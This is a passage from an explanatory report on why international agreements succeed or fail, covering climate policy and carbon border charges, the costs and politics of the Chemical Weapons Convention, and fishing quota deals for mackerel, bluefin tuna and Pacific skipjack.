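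Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, doubts that free riding is the main obstacle. She told Inside Climate News that fossil fuel companies have captured the political process, because firms that expect to lose from climate policy fight hard against it. If she is right, a treaty with better incentives for states would still fail in countries where those companies are strong. Both explanations can be true, since a government under pressure from coal companies can also cite other countries' inaction as a reason to wait.

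### The treaty or cheaper technology?

Renewable power capacity has grown three times faster since the Paris Agreement than forecasters expected, and solar power seven times faster, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). Forecasters in 2015 already knew what most governments had pledged, so the pledges alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

The price of solar power had also begun to fall long before the Paris Agreement. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the cost of electricity from large solar farms dropped by 58 per cent between 2010 and 2015. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), traced the fall in the cost of solar panels from 1980 to 2012 to causes such as cheaper materials, better efficiency and larger factories. They attributed about 60 per cent of the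 fall to policies that enlarged the market, such as Germany's guaranteed prices for solar electricity. Governments therefore did much to make solar power cheap, but through national subsidies that predated the agreement.

Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of policy from that of the economy. In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) compared 133 countries as they passed climate laws between 1999 and 2016, allowing for differences in income and other factors. They estimated that the laws had prevented about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, roughly a year of global emissions. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) looked for sudden drops in emissions, then checked whether a new policy had come into force around the same time. Among some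 1,500 policies in 41 countries, they found 63 cases of large reductions, totalling between 0.6 billion and 1.8 billion tonnes.

These studies show that some policies work, but not that Paris caused governments to adopt them. Economists cannot easily repeat the comparisons they made for Kyoto, because almost every country joined Paris, leaving no good comparison group. Influence also runs both ways, since a pledge can encourage a company to build a battery factory, and cheap batteries make it easier for a government to pledge more.

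Cheaper technology probably explains more of the progress than the treaty does. In many places solar and wind power are now so cheap that a state gains by building them whatever other states do. In 2015 India planned to double its coal production, and Barrett argued that other countries should have offered to pay the extra cost of a cleaner alternative. Low-carbon sources now make up more than half of India's generating capacity. That figure measures capacity rather than output, and solar panels produce nothing at night, though batteries help. The world's emissions from fossil fuels still rose slightly in 2025. Substitutes remain expensive for steel, cement and long-distance flights, so a pledge to cut those emissions still means accepting a real cost.

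### Making outsiders pay

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus, one of the economists who had estimated Kyoto's cost, proposed a remedy for free riding. Club members would keep their domestic carbon prices at or above an agreed minimum. They would also charge the same percentage tariff on every import from a non-member, however cleanly it was made.

Nordhaus simulated which of 15 regions would join a climate club, with minimum carbon prices for members from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs on non-members from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no effective club lasted. At $25 a tonne, all or nearly all regions joined with a tariff of only 2 or 3 per cent. A price of $50 needed a higher tariff, and at $100 many regions stayed out even with a tariff of 10 per cent. Doubling the carbon price more than doubles the cost of membership, because each further cut in emissions is more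 expensive than the last, but it doesn't increase the harm a given tariff does to non-members.

A uniform tariff avoids the need to measure the carbon in every product, which worried Barrett, but it does not resolve his doubts about whether governments would carry out the threat or whether others would accept it. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he proposed changing international trade law to forbid retaliation. His most successful clubs also had a carbon price well below what European companies paid for emissions permits in 2025.

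The European Union's charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, began to apply in January 2026 and covers only iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price tied to that of European permits. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel caused 2 tonnes of emissions, permits cost €75 and the steelmaker had paid a carbon price of €15 per tonne of emissions at home. The full charge would be 2 × (€75 − €15), or €120. If the steelmaker's own government raised its carbon price to €75, the charge would disappear and that government, rather than the EU, would collect the money.

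The charge gives exporting countries some reason to tax carbon, but a weaker one than Nordhaus's tariff would. It affects only a few industries, and a company can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. The European Union is phasing in the full rate through 2034 as it withdraws its own factories' free permits. Importers will buy their first certificates in 2027. It is too early to measure the effect on other countries' policies.

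Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries criticised the charge at Antalya as a unilateral European trade measure. Countries threatened by the ozone treaty's trade ban could escape it by joining that treaty, but joining Paris does not exempt a country from the charge. An Indian steelmaker faces the same rules as an American one, although India is a party to the agreement and the United States is not.

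## What did the chemical weapons ban cost governments and chemical companies?

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves governments much less freedom than the Paris Agreement does. A member must destroy any chemical weapons it has by a fixed date and let foreign inspectors into private chemical plants. Before the United States ratified it, opponents warned that the inspections would burden companies heavily. The U.S. government estimated that American companies spent about $630,000 on declarations and inspections in 2015. Destroying the American stockpile cost about $40 billion.

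### Which plants the treaty covers

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have ordinary uses. Ink makers use thiodiglycol, for example, which one reaction can turn into mustard gas. The negotiators therefore sorted chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how close they are to a weapon and how much civilian industry needs them. The treaty also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic (carbon-based) chemicals, because some of those plants could switch to making weapons.

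| Group | Plants that must declare | Notice of inspection | Plants open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons such as sarin, and direct ingredients with almost no civilian use | Makers of more than 100 grams a year | 24 hours | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2: direct ingredients with some commercial use | Makers and users, usually of more than 1 tonne | 48 hours | 229 | 42 |
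| Schedule 3: chemicals with wide commercial use | Makers of more than 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Makers of more than 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | 4,441 | 137 |

The plant and inspection counts come from the annual report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025), which carries out the treaty. The notice periods come from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (2024). The limit is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements. Oil refineries, breweries and makers of plastics or explosives are exempt.

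The conservative National Center for Public Policy Research (1997) objected in *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the treaty lets states possess phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies used in the First World War. Manufacturers need large quantities of both to make plastics. The negotiators put them in Schedule 3, so companies may make and sell them, but no member may use them as weapons.

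### One plant's declaration and inspection

An American plant that makes 5,000 tonnes a year of an unlisted organic chemical for paint, for example, sends the Commerce Department a short form each year. The form gives the plant's location, a contact and a broad range for its output, but not which chemicals it makes. Completing it takes 5.3 hours, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2016). At the bureau's rate of $52 an hour, including overheads, that costs the company about $280. A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals must check three years of production, processing and consumption, and its declaration takes about 12 hours.

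If the OPCW selects the paint-chemical plant for inspection, the company gets five days' notice. It gathers its records and tells the Commerce Department, whose officials will escort the inspectors, which information is secret. The inspectors usually stay for two days to check that the declaration was accurate and that the plant is not making any Schedule 1 chemicals. If the company refuses to admit them, the government must obtain a warrant. American law exempts what the inspectors learn from freedom-of-information requests and punishes officials or inspectors who leak it.

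The 14 inspections of American plants in the 2015 financial year cost the companies an average of $7,218 per inspection and the federal government $15,686. The bureau also estimates that an inspection takes 577 hours of a company's time, or about $30,000 at the bureau's hourly rate. According to a footnote, the estimate of hours comes from practice inspections of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 plants before the rules took effect, so the $7,218 average, which is based on companies' reports, is a better guide.

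At the worldwide rate for 2024, a plant like this one would be inspected about once every 32 years. Its declarations and inspections together would cost roughly $500 a year. That figure excludes the cost of any production lost or secrets revealed during an inspection, which the bureau does not try to estimate.

The treaty affected fewer companies than even its supporters had expected. In 1997 the Commerce Department forecast that about 2,000 American plant sites would file declarations and about 40 a year would be inspected. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that 725 respondents spend a total of 15,815 hours a year.

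Worldwide, the OPCW inspected 241 plants a year before the pandemic, about 80 in each of 2020 and 2021, and 200 in 2024. In 2024, inspectors were never left uncertain whether a plant was complying, but in 108 cases they asked for more information in the declaration. They took samples for analysis at only six sites. Routine inspections are good at correcting paperwork, but a government that wanted to make a small amount of nerve agent would probably do it at a site it had never declared.

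Under the treaty, any member can request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW searches a site in another member state, even if that site was never declared. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, or in 2024.

### Why the chemical industry wanted the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association represented about 190 companies with more than 90 per cent of American capacity to make basic chemicals. Its president, Frederick Webber, said in testimony recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that the association had worked with American negotiators for close to 20 years. He said it had helped write the rules on inspections and record-keeping, then tested them in practice inspections. Its first concern was protecting trade secrets.

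Webber also argued that the treaty would make other countries do what the United States already did. American companies faced what he called the world's toughest controls on exporting weapons ingredients, so they stood to gain if foreign rivals faced similar ones. DuPont had wanted the ozone treaty to bind its competitors for much the same reason.

Staying out would also have cost the industry sales, because the treaty restricts trade with non-parties. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a White House fact sheet archived by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the association's estimate that this would put $600 million a year of American sales at risk. The estimate came from a lobby group, counts sales rather than profits, and was only about 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in exports. But even a loss a hundredth as large would have been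 several times the yearly cost of forms and inspections.

The United States had insisted on these trade restrictions under Presidents Reagan and Bush to pressure countries that stayed out of the treaty. By April 1997, the restrictions were about to apply to American companies.

### The opposition and the Senate vote

Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate committee, said the association spoke for big companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses, and perhaps 8,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who argued that large companies cope well with regulation, which helps keep smaller competitors out. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested the association supported the treaty because its members hoped to sell dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such charges shameful, and the Commerce Department said American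 export controls would stay in place.

The complaint about small businesses was weak. One witness against the treaty owned a pipe company, but Senator Joe Biden pointed out that the company would face no inspections. An association of mostly small chemical makers supported ratification, and the National Federation of Independent Business denied opposing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*.

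Spying was a more serious worry. Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, described a practice inspection at a rocket propellant plant. Investigators took samples from outside the building and used them to work out classified ingredients and details of the manufacturing process. She said an inspector could also carry a sampling device disguised as a ballpoint pen. A Commerce Department official replied that escorts would control where inspectors went and how they used their instruments. Bailey answered that an inspector could still take samples secretly and analyze them elsewhere to get the same data.

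Supporters withdrew the treaty from the Senate floor in September 1996 because they were unsure they had the votes. By the following spring they faced a deadline, since the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. The Senate approved it 74 to 26 on 24 April, seven votes more than the required two-thirds, and the United States ratified it the next day. Bowman (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a briefing for Congress, reports that the White House and the senators had agreed on 28 conditions and that the Senate voted down five others.

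Some of the conditions weakened the inspections. One prohibits sending samples to laboratories abroad. The law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security, a right the treaty does not give its members. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* argued that Congress had undercut its own achievement. The United States was reluctant to join and did so on terms that made the treaty less effective, as Japan and Canada did when they won forest credits under Kyoto.

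### Trade with countries outside the treaty

Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-parties, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. They may still export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party if its government certifies that the buyer will use them for a permitted purpose. In their latest reports, seven members declared such exports, to three non-parties.

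The trade ban therefore covers only a small part of the trade. Members reported moving about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals across borders in 2023, compared with 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. The ban was a real threat to a large exporter like the United States, but it costs the four remaining non-members little, and they still haven't joined.

The ban also can't explain why most members joined the treaty. Only 80 of the 193 have any plants to declare. The other 113 had to do little more than pass a law and file reports, and they gained some benefits from joining. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the OPCW's help with the peaceful uses of chemistry as an incentive to take part. In 2024 the organisation ran courses and other programmes for 2,765 experts.

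Governments also keep poor track of the trade they allow. The exporter's and importer's reports disagreed on 567 of the 807 large transfers between members in 2023. Most of these mismatches are probably clerical, but there are so many that a diverted shipment would be hard to notice.

### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight states declared a total of about 72,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had some 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 27,800 tonnes (30,600 US tons, according to Federal News Network). The others were Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Syria and a state that asked the OPCW not to name it. The OPCW has confirmed that all the weapons they declared have been destroyed.

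The American programme cost about 25 times its original estimate.

| Date | Expected total cost ($ billion) | Share of stockpile destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 1980s | 1.7 | 0% |
| July 1995 | 11.9 | 2% |
| October 2003 | more than 25 | 26% |
| July 2023 | 40 to 42 | 100% |

The first two estimates come from *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (1995), testimony by GAO, Congress's audit office, and the third comes from GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2003). The final cost is an outside estimate. Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) cites an arms control advocate's figure of $40 billion, and Task & Purpose (2023) cites the New York Times' figure of $42 billion. Part of the increase is inflation, because the estimates are in different years' dollars.

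The army planned to burn the weapons in nine incinerators, and people living nearby objected. GAO's *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997) found that the cost and timing of disposal depended largely on whether states and local communities accepted the method, and that reaching agreement always took longer than the army expected. The Defense Department later blamed slower destruction rates, new environmental rules and weapons in worse condition than it had thought.

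By January 2012 the army had destroyed about 90 per cent of the stockpile, according to PEO ACWA (2026), the army office responsible for the rest. Congress had ordered it to find an alternative to incineration for the last two sites, in Colorado and Kentucky. At the Colorado plant, robots drained mustard gas from shells, and workers broke it down with hot water and a caustic chemical. Microbes then digested the remaining liquid, leaving water and salt. The Kentucky plant broke down nerve agent in a similar way, but the next stage proved unsafe, so contractors shipped the resulting liquid to an incinerator.

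The Department of Defense's *Chem Demil-ACWA December 2022 SAR* (2022) records that these two sites held 3,136 tons. In the department's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable on the Successful Destruction*, officials put the cost of destroying the weapons there at a little over $13.5 billion, and the cost of closing the plants at another $2 billion to $3 billion. Destruction cost about $4.3 million a ton, compared with roughly $1 million for the rest of the stockpile, and much of the difference was spent on satisfying people who lived nearby.

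Most of the $40 billion should not count as a cost of the treaty. In 1985, Congress ordered the army to begin destroying the stockpile, and the army planned to finish in 1994, three years before the treaty took effect. But the treaty did make the job harder to abandon. A government with no obligation to other states might have left the last weapons in storage rather than pay $4.3 million a ton to destroy them.

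The treaty required members to finish destroying their chemical weapons by 2007 and allowed an extension of up to five years. Russia and the United States both received extensions to 2012 and missed them. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023. The other members asked for extra reports but imposed no penalty. Punishing the two countries would not have sped up the work, and both were plainly trying to finish it.

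### Paying for Russia's share

Russia had the largest stockpile of chemical weapons and, in the 1990s, very little money. The National Center for Public Policy Research predicted in 1997 that Russia would not ratify the treaty without a promise of billions of dollars in American aid. One of the U.S. Senate's conditions for approving the treaty required the United States to reject any Russian attempt to make ratification depend on such aid. Russia ratified that November without a formal bargain, but American help was already under way.

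The United States eventually committed about $1 billion to help Russia destroy its chemical weapons, most of it for a destruction plant at Shchuchye, near the Urals. Germany, Britain, Canada, Italy and others also paid for equipment and buildings. Russia paid most of the cost itself, which by most accounts came to several billion dollars.

The aid was a side payment, but it clearly benefited the donors too, who worried that someone might steal or sell the weapons. A 1996 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism*, called the treaty the United States' only means of eliminating Russia's stockpile. The United States helped eliminate that larger arsenal for about a fortieth of what it spent destroying its own.

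The money also gave the donors some leverage, but they found it hard to use. US law required the Bush administration to certify Russia's commitment to arms control before providing further aid. In 2002 the administration told Congress it could not do this, and that it wanted to know more about Russia's earlier work on new chemical agents. Withholding the money put pressure on Russia but also delayed the destruction of weapons the United States wanted gone.

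### Syria, Russia and the weapons nobody declared

The OPCW can confirm only the destruction of what states declare. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared a stockpile, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had gone on to use sarin and chlorine.

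Syria amended its declaration 20 times as inspectors questioned it, admitting to another production plant, four more research sites and work on six more chemical agents. The treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this did not make the government more cooperative. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 problems that inspectors had raised were still unresolved, and they involved potentially large quantities of agents and munitions.

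President Assad fled Syria in December 2024, and OPCW experts began visiting sites with the new authorities' help in March 2025. The change of government did more to open Syria's chemical weapons programme to inspection than a decade of questioning and the loss of Syria's vote in the OPCW.

American officials also accuse Russia of keeping weapons it never declared. They cite the nerve agent attacks on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England in 2018 and on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks. An assassination requires so little nerve agent that no system of plant inspections could be expected to find it.

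Ukraine and Russia accuse each other of using chemical weapons on the battlefield. After an incident near the village of Illinka in September 2024, Ukraine gave an OPCW team a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench. Two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in the samples. Police may use CS against rioters, but the treaty forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. The OPCW team did not determine who had used it. The United States had already accused Russia that May of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in 2025 that Russian use was widespread. Russia denies the accusations.

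In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council, but the members did not suspend its rights as they had Syria's. The treaty's formal penalties are weak against any state willing to ignore them, especially a powerful one.

### Did states give up weapons they still wanted?

The United States had mostly stopped wanting its chemical weapons by the time it ratified the ban. Many were decades old, and federal auditors warned in 1995 that one type of rocket was dangerous to store and that the army couldn't predict how long it would remain safe. American forces had nuclear weapons and accurate conventional ones to deter or respond to an attack. Congress had already decided to destroy the stockpile, so senators who opposed ratification didn't need to defend it and argued instead that other states would cheat.

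The American military kept tear gas, which it still valued for purposes such as rescuing downed pilots and controlling prisoners. The Senate barred the president from changing a 1975 order that allowed such uses (Congressional Record, 1997).

Governments did make some sacrifice. The United States was still making new nerve agent shells in 1990, which suggests that some officers thought them useful. India declared in a 1992 agreement with Pakistan that it had no chemical weapons, but after joining the ban it revealed about 1,000 tonnes and destroyed them. The United States and India also gave up the option of answering a chemical attack with chemical weapons, though each had other ways to retaliate.

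States that valued the weapons more were less willing to give them up. Syria joined under threat of attack and kept part of its programme. Egypt has long refused to join while Israel stays outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. North Korea, which South Korea believes has thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, has never signed.

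## Why do some fish quota agreements hold and others fail?

Most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention renounced weapons they had never owned or no longer wanted. Governments that share a fish stock, by contrast, all want to keep fishing it, and one fleet can catch whatever another leaves. Some have kept to a limit for decades, while others, including rich countries with good scientific advice, have overfished their shared stock year after year.

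### How governments set a quota

A quota usually starts with scientific advice. In the north-east Atlantic, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) estimates the size of each stock from catch records, surveys and tagged fish, and advises how much fleets should catch the next year. Governments then agree on a total allowable catch, which can differ from the advice, and divide it into national shares. Each government distributes its share among its boats.

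Coastal states (those whose waters the fish pass through) negotiate the total catch and each state's share. A regional commission makes the rules for international waters. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) can adopt a rule over a member's opposition, but a member that formally objects in time does not have to follow it. If three members object, the rule binds nobody. The commission for Atlantic tuna has a similar opt-out. States are more willing to join if the others cannot overrule them, but the state whose fishing the others most want to limit can use the opt-out to exempt itself.

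### Mackerel: agreeing on the total but not the shares

Six coastal states, counting the European Union as one, fish for north-east Atlantic mackerel. Russia does too, mainly in international waters. For 2021 the coastal states accepted the total catch of 852,284 tonnes that ICES had advised, but each then set its own quota. The *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2022), which their delegations signed in London, lists those quotas.

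| | Quota it set for 2021 (tonnes) | Share of the agreed total |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 298,299 | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 222,288 | 26% |
| European Union | 198,063 | 23% |
| Faroe Islands | 167,048 | 20% |
| Iceland | 140,627 | 17% |
| Russia | 120,423 | 14% |
| Greenland | 60,000 | 7% |
| Total | 1,206,748 | 142% |

After accounting for quota swaps and amounts carried over from 2020, every fleet stayed within its quota except the British fleet, which exceeded its quota by only 2 per cent. Together the fleets still caught 27 per cent more than ICES had advised, because the national quotas added up to more than the advised catch.

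The claims grew partly because the fish moved. Icelandic boats caught 363 tonnes of mackerel in 2005 and 159,263 tonnes in 2011, as the stock spread into Iceland's waters. The EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands agreed on shares in 2014, but Iceland refused to take part, according to the Irish government statement *Minister McConalogue calls on the EU to firmly reject Norway’s unilateral, opportunistic*. The agreement expired at the end of 2020, when Britain became a separate coastal state, and Norway raised its share from 22.5 to 35 per cent. The Norwegian government justified the increase by citing the larger amount of mackerel now in its waters (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries, *Norway establishes a national quota for Northeast Atlantic Mackerel for 2021*, 2021).

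Ireland called the increase opportunistic. The EU prefers shares based on past catches, which favour its fleets, while Norway prefers shares based on where the fish are. The shares could add up to 100 per cent if every state used the same principle, but not if each uses the one that suits it.

In December 2022 the six parties agreed on a total catch for 2023 and set a "hard deadline" of 31 March to agree on how to divide it. They missed the deadline, and that year's catch was 35 per cent above the advice. In October 2024 they accepted ICES's figure for 2025 but again left each party to set its own quota, according to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*.

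ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) reports that catches had exceeded the advised amount by an average of 39 per cent since 2010. It puts the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below the critical limit of 3.07 million, under which the stock may produce too few young fish. ICES cut its advised catch for 2026 by 70 per cent, to 174,357 tonnes. The cut reflects overfishing, but also a revised method of assessing the stock and an expectation that few young fish would join it.

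### Why the fleets resist cuts

Trawler owners cannot easily replace the income they earn from mackerel, even though shoppers can buy herring or chicken instead. The boats and factories are equipped for fish that swim in large shoals, and other such species have quotas too. For 2026, ICES advised lower catches of blue whiting, horse mackerel and boarfish as well as mackerel. Fishing companies can't develop another stock of mackerel in the way that chemical companies could make other products when governments banned CFCs.

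Quota cuts cause immediate losses in identifiable places. *ICES advice*, from Ireland's seafood development agency BIM, estimates that the advised cuts across all species would reduce the value of Irish catches by €63 million. Ireland's mackerel quota would fall from 39,914 tonnes to about 10,907. The country's fleets and factories for mackerel and similar fish directly employ more than 600 people, many of them around the port of Killybegs.

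The benefit of catching less is uncertain and shared with every other fleet. The 29,000 tonnes of mackerel that Irish boats would leave in the sea are about 1 per cent of the spawning stock. ICES saw a substantial chance that the stock would still be below its critical limit in 2027 even if nobody caught any mackerel in 2026.

| Total catch in 2026 (tonnes) | Chance that the stock is below the critical limit in 2027 |
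|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 174,357 (ICES's advice) | 50% |
| 299,010 | 57% |
| 755,143 (estimated 2025 catch) | 79% |

A minister who accepts the full cut will therefore have unemployed constituents within months and may have no recovery to show them. But delay risks a collapse, which would cost these ports far more than the cut. In Blue Marine Foundation's *Mackerel fishing should be cut by 70% to prevent stock collapse*, one of the campaign group's managers warns that boats cannot catch this fish anywhere else.

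### A deal among four, and a limit on Russia

In December 2025 Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed to set their quotas as shares of 299,010 tonnes. The *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) covers the period through 2028 and gives the four shares totalling 79.45 per cent. Their combined quota is therefore about 237,600 tonnes, 36 per cent more than ICES had advised for all countries together.

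Scotland's rural affairs secretary, Mairi Gougeon, told World Fishing, a trade magazine, that the total balanced the stock's recovery against harm to fishing communities. ICES's table partly supports this, because the higher total adds only 7 percentage points to the risk in 2027. But that estimate is based on fleets catching no more than 299,010 tonnes. Gougeon put the coastal states' combined claims at about 107.5 per cent of the total, compared with almost 118 per cent without the deal. Russia claimed another 22.5 per cent.

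Trading fishing access and quota helped the four reach agreement. Britain has mackerel grounds that its neighbours want to use. European fishing companies told FiskerForum, a trade news site, that in 2023 Britain let Norwegian boats catch up to 60 per cent of Norway's quota there on condition that Norway reduced its claim. A British–Faroese agreement, the *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* (2024), stops applying if either side changes its share. In the 2025 deal, transfers from the other three raised Britain's share from 25.36 to 30.55 per cent, a gain of about 15,500 tonnes.

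The EU and Greenland did not join the agreement. According to Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*, the EU industry complained that it rewarded states for inflating their quotas. The figures partly support this, since Norway's share before transfers was 28.24 per cent, less than the 35 per cent it had claimed but well above its earlier 22.5 per cent. If governments expect the next agreement to reflect recent claims, they have another reason to claim too much now.

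The same industry wanted the EU to use trade measures, because the EU is the main market for its neighbours' fish. The EU has used them before. In August 2013 it banned imports of herring and mackerel from the Faroe Islands, which had more than tripled their herring quota. It lifted the ban a year later, after the Faroese government set a much lower quota. Norway would be a harder target, since European factories depend heavily on Norwegian fish.

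The EU and its neighbours found it easier to act together against Russia, which had set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes for 2026. In June the other NEAFC members limited Russian catches in international waters to 1,495 tonnes, according to PerishableNews' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). Russia objected, but other states can still refuse to serve its ships. NEAFC members may not refuel Russian boats that exceed the limit or take fish from them at sea. The EU, Britain and Iceland also close their ports to ships carrying the excess. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* reports that the EU had turned ships away by the end of August.

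ICES's catch figures don't support the European Commission's decision to blame Russia in particular for the overfishing. Russia caught 9 per cent of the mackerel in 2024, while Norway caught 28 per cent and Britain 25 per cent. The coalition is also not fully united, since the Faroe Islands recently transferred 8,080 tonnes of mackerel quota to Russia, according to *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту* on the Russian trade site Fishnews.

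In October 2026 the six coastal states agreed on a total catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027. They again followed ICES's advice and again did not agree on how to share the catch. ICES had doubled the catch it advised, although *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, puts the stock only just above the critical limit. In November NEAFC adopted the total by majority vote, with 1,765 tonnes for Russia and penalties for exceeding it. Russia voted against, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*.

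Norway and Russia manage to share other fish. *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that they agreed that same October on Barents Sea quotas for 2027, despite disputes over access to ports and fishing grounds. Only two states bargain there, and since the 1970s they have split the cod equally after setting some aside for other countries. They argue each year only about the total, and neither can raise its own catch simply by announcing a larger share. This does not guarantee restraint. They set the 2025 cod quota about 9 per cent above the scientific advice.

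### How bluefin tuna recovered

Atlantic bluefin tuna once looked at least as badly managed as mackerel. A large bluefin can sell for thousands of dollars in Japan. In 2006, scientists at the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which sets the quotas, advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes a year from the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. ICCAT's members set 29,500 tonnes for 2007, and the scientists later estimated that boats had caught about 61,000 that year. In 2008, a review panel that ICCAT had commissioned wrote that many people regarded the management of this fishery as "an international disgrace".

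The members then cut the quota by more than half and kept it low until the stock had grown.

| Year | Total allowable catch, eastern stock (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 29,500 |
| 2010 | 13,500 |
| 2011–2012 | 12,900 |
| 2018 | 28,200 |
| 2020–2022 | 36,000 |
| 2023–2025 | 40,570 |
| 2026–2028 | about 48,400 |

An outside threat made the cuts more attractive. In 2009 Monaco proposed to ban all international trade in bluefin under the treaty on endangered species. The ban would have closed the Japanese market to every exporter, however carefully it fished. ICCAT made its deepest cut that November, four months before the vote on Monaco's proposal. Governments rejected the proposal by 68 votes to 20. Japan had led the opposition and now had good reason to show that ICCAT could manage the fish.

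ICCAT also made cheating harder. Every shipment needed documents tracing the fish to a boat with a quota, and Japanese importers could not legally buy fish without them. Observers sailed on the large net boats, which could fish for only a few weeks a year, and European governments paid owners to scrap vessels. These checks were practical because most of the catch passed through a small number of boats, fattening farms and buyers. They did not stop all illegal trade. In 2018 the European police agency Europol broke up a smuggling network and estimated the illegal trade at 2,500 tonnes a year, about 9 per cent of that year's quota.

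It also helped that unusually many young fish had survived in the early 2000s and matured just as the cuts took effect. Scientists now think the stock was in less danger than they had feared. The lower catches still mattered, because boats could otherwise have taken the young fish before they bred.

ICCAT normally adopts the total and the national quotas in a single decision, so its members cannot agree to a low total and then set their own quotas. Some have objected to their quotas, but not enough to undo the limit. The total has since grown, which has made it easier to divide because a newcomer can receive more without anyone else catching less. Britain's annual quota rose from 63 tonnes to 230.65 tonnes for 2026–2028, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes British parliamentary papers. Mackerel negotiators, by contrast, have had to divide a shrinking total.

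### Selling days at sea

Eight Pacific island states, including Papua New Guinea, Kiribati and Micronesia, earn income from a fishing limit they set together as the Parties to the Nauru Agreement. Their waters supply roughly half the world's skipjack, the tuna most often found in cans. Foreign companies own most of the boats that catch it, and for years they kept licence fees low by making the islands compete for their business.

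Since 2007 the eight states have limited how many days large net boats may fish in their waters. They divide about 45,000 days a year among themselves, and each state sells its days to boat owners. In 2012 they set a minimum price of $5,000 a day, which they later raised to $8,000. At that price, 45,000 days bring in at least $360 million. Their combined annual income from the fishery rose from about $60 million in 2010 to about $500 million by the end of the decade.

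A member that sold extra days cheaply could still gain at the others' expense. The shared minimum price and trading in days both discourage this. With trading, a state whose waters hold few fish that year can sell its days to a neighbour instead of cutting its price. The members also license boats only if they stay out of certain pockets of international waters. This reduces leakage, because a boat that fished there would lose access to much richer grounds.

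The islands bear little of the cost of the limit. Most of it falls on fleets from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, China and the United States. The islands resemble oil exporters that restrict supply to raise the price. Their agreement would be harder to maintain if the islands had to lay off their own crews.

The evidence that the scheme makes money is stronger than the evidence that it protects fish. Scientists consider the region's main tuna stocks healthy, but skipjack was plentiful before the scheme began. A limit on fishing days is also looser than a limit on tonnes, because owners can catch more each day with bigger boats and better equipment.

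### Sharing sealskins

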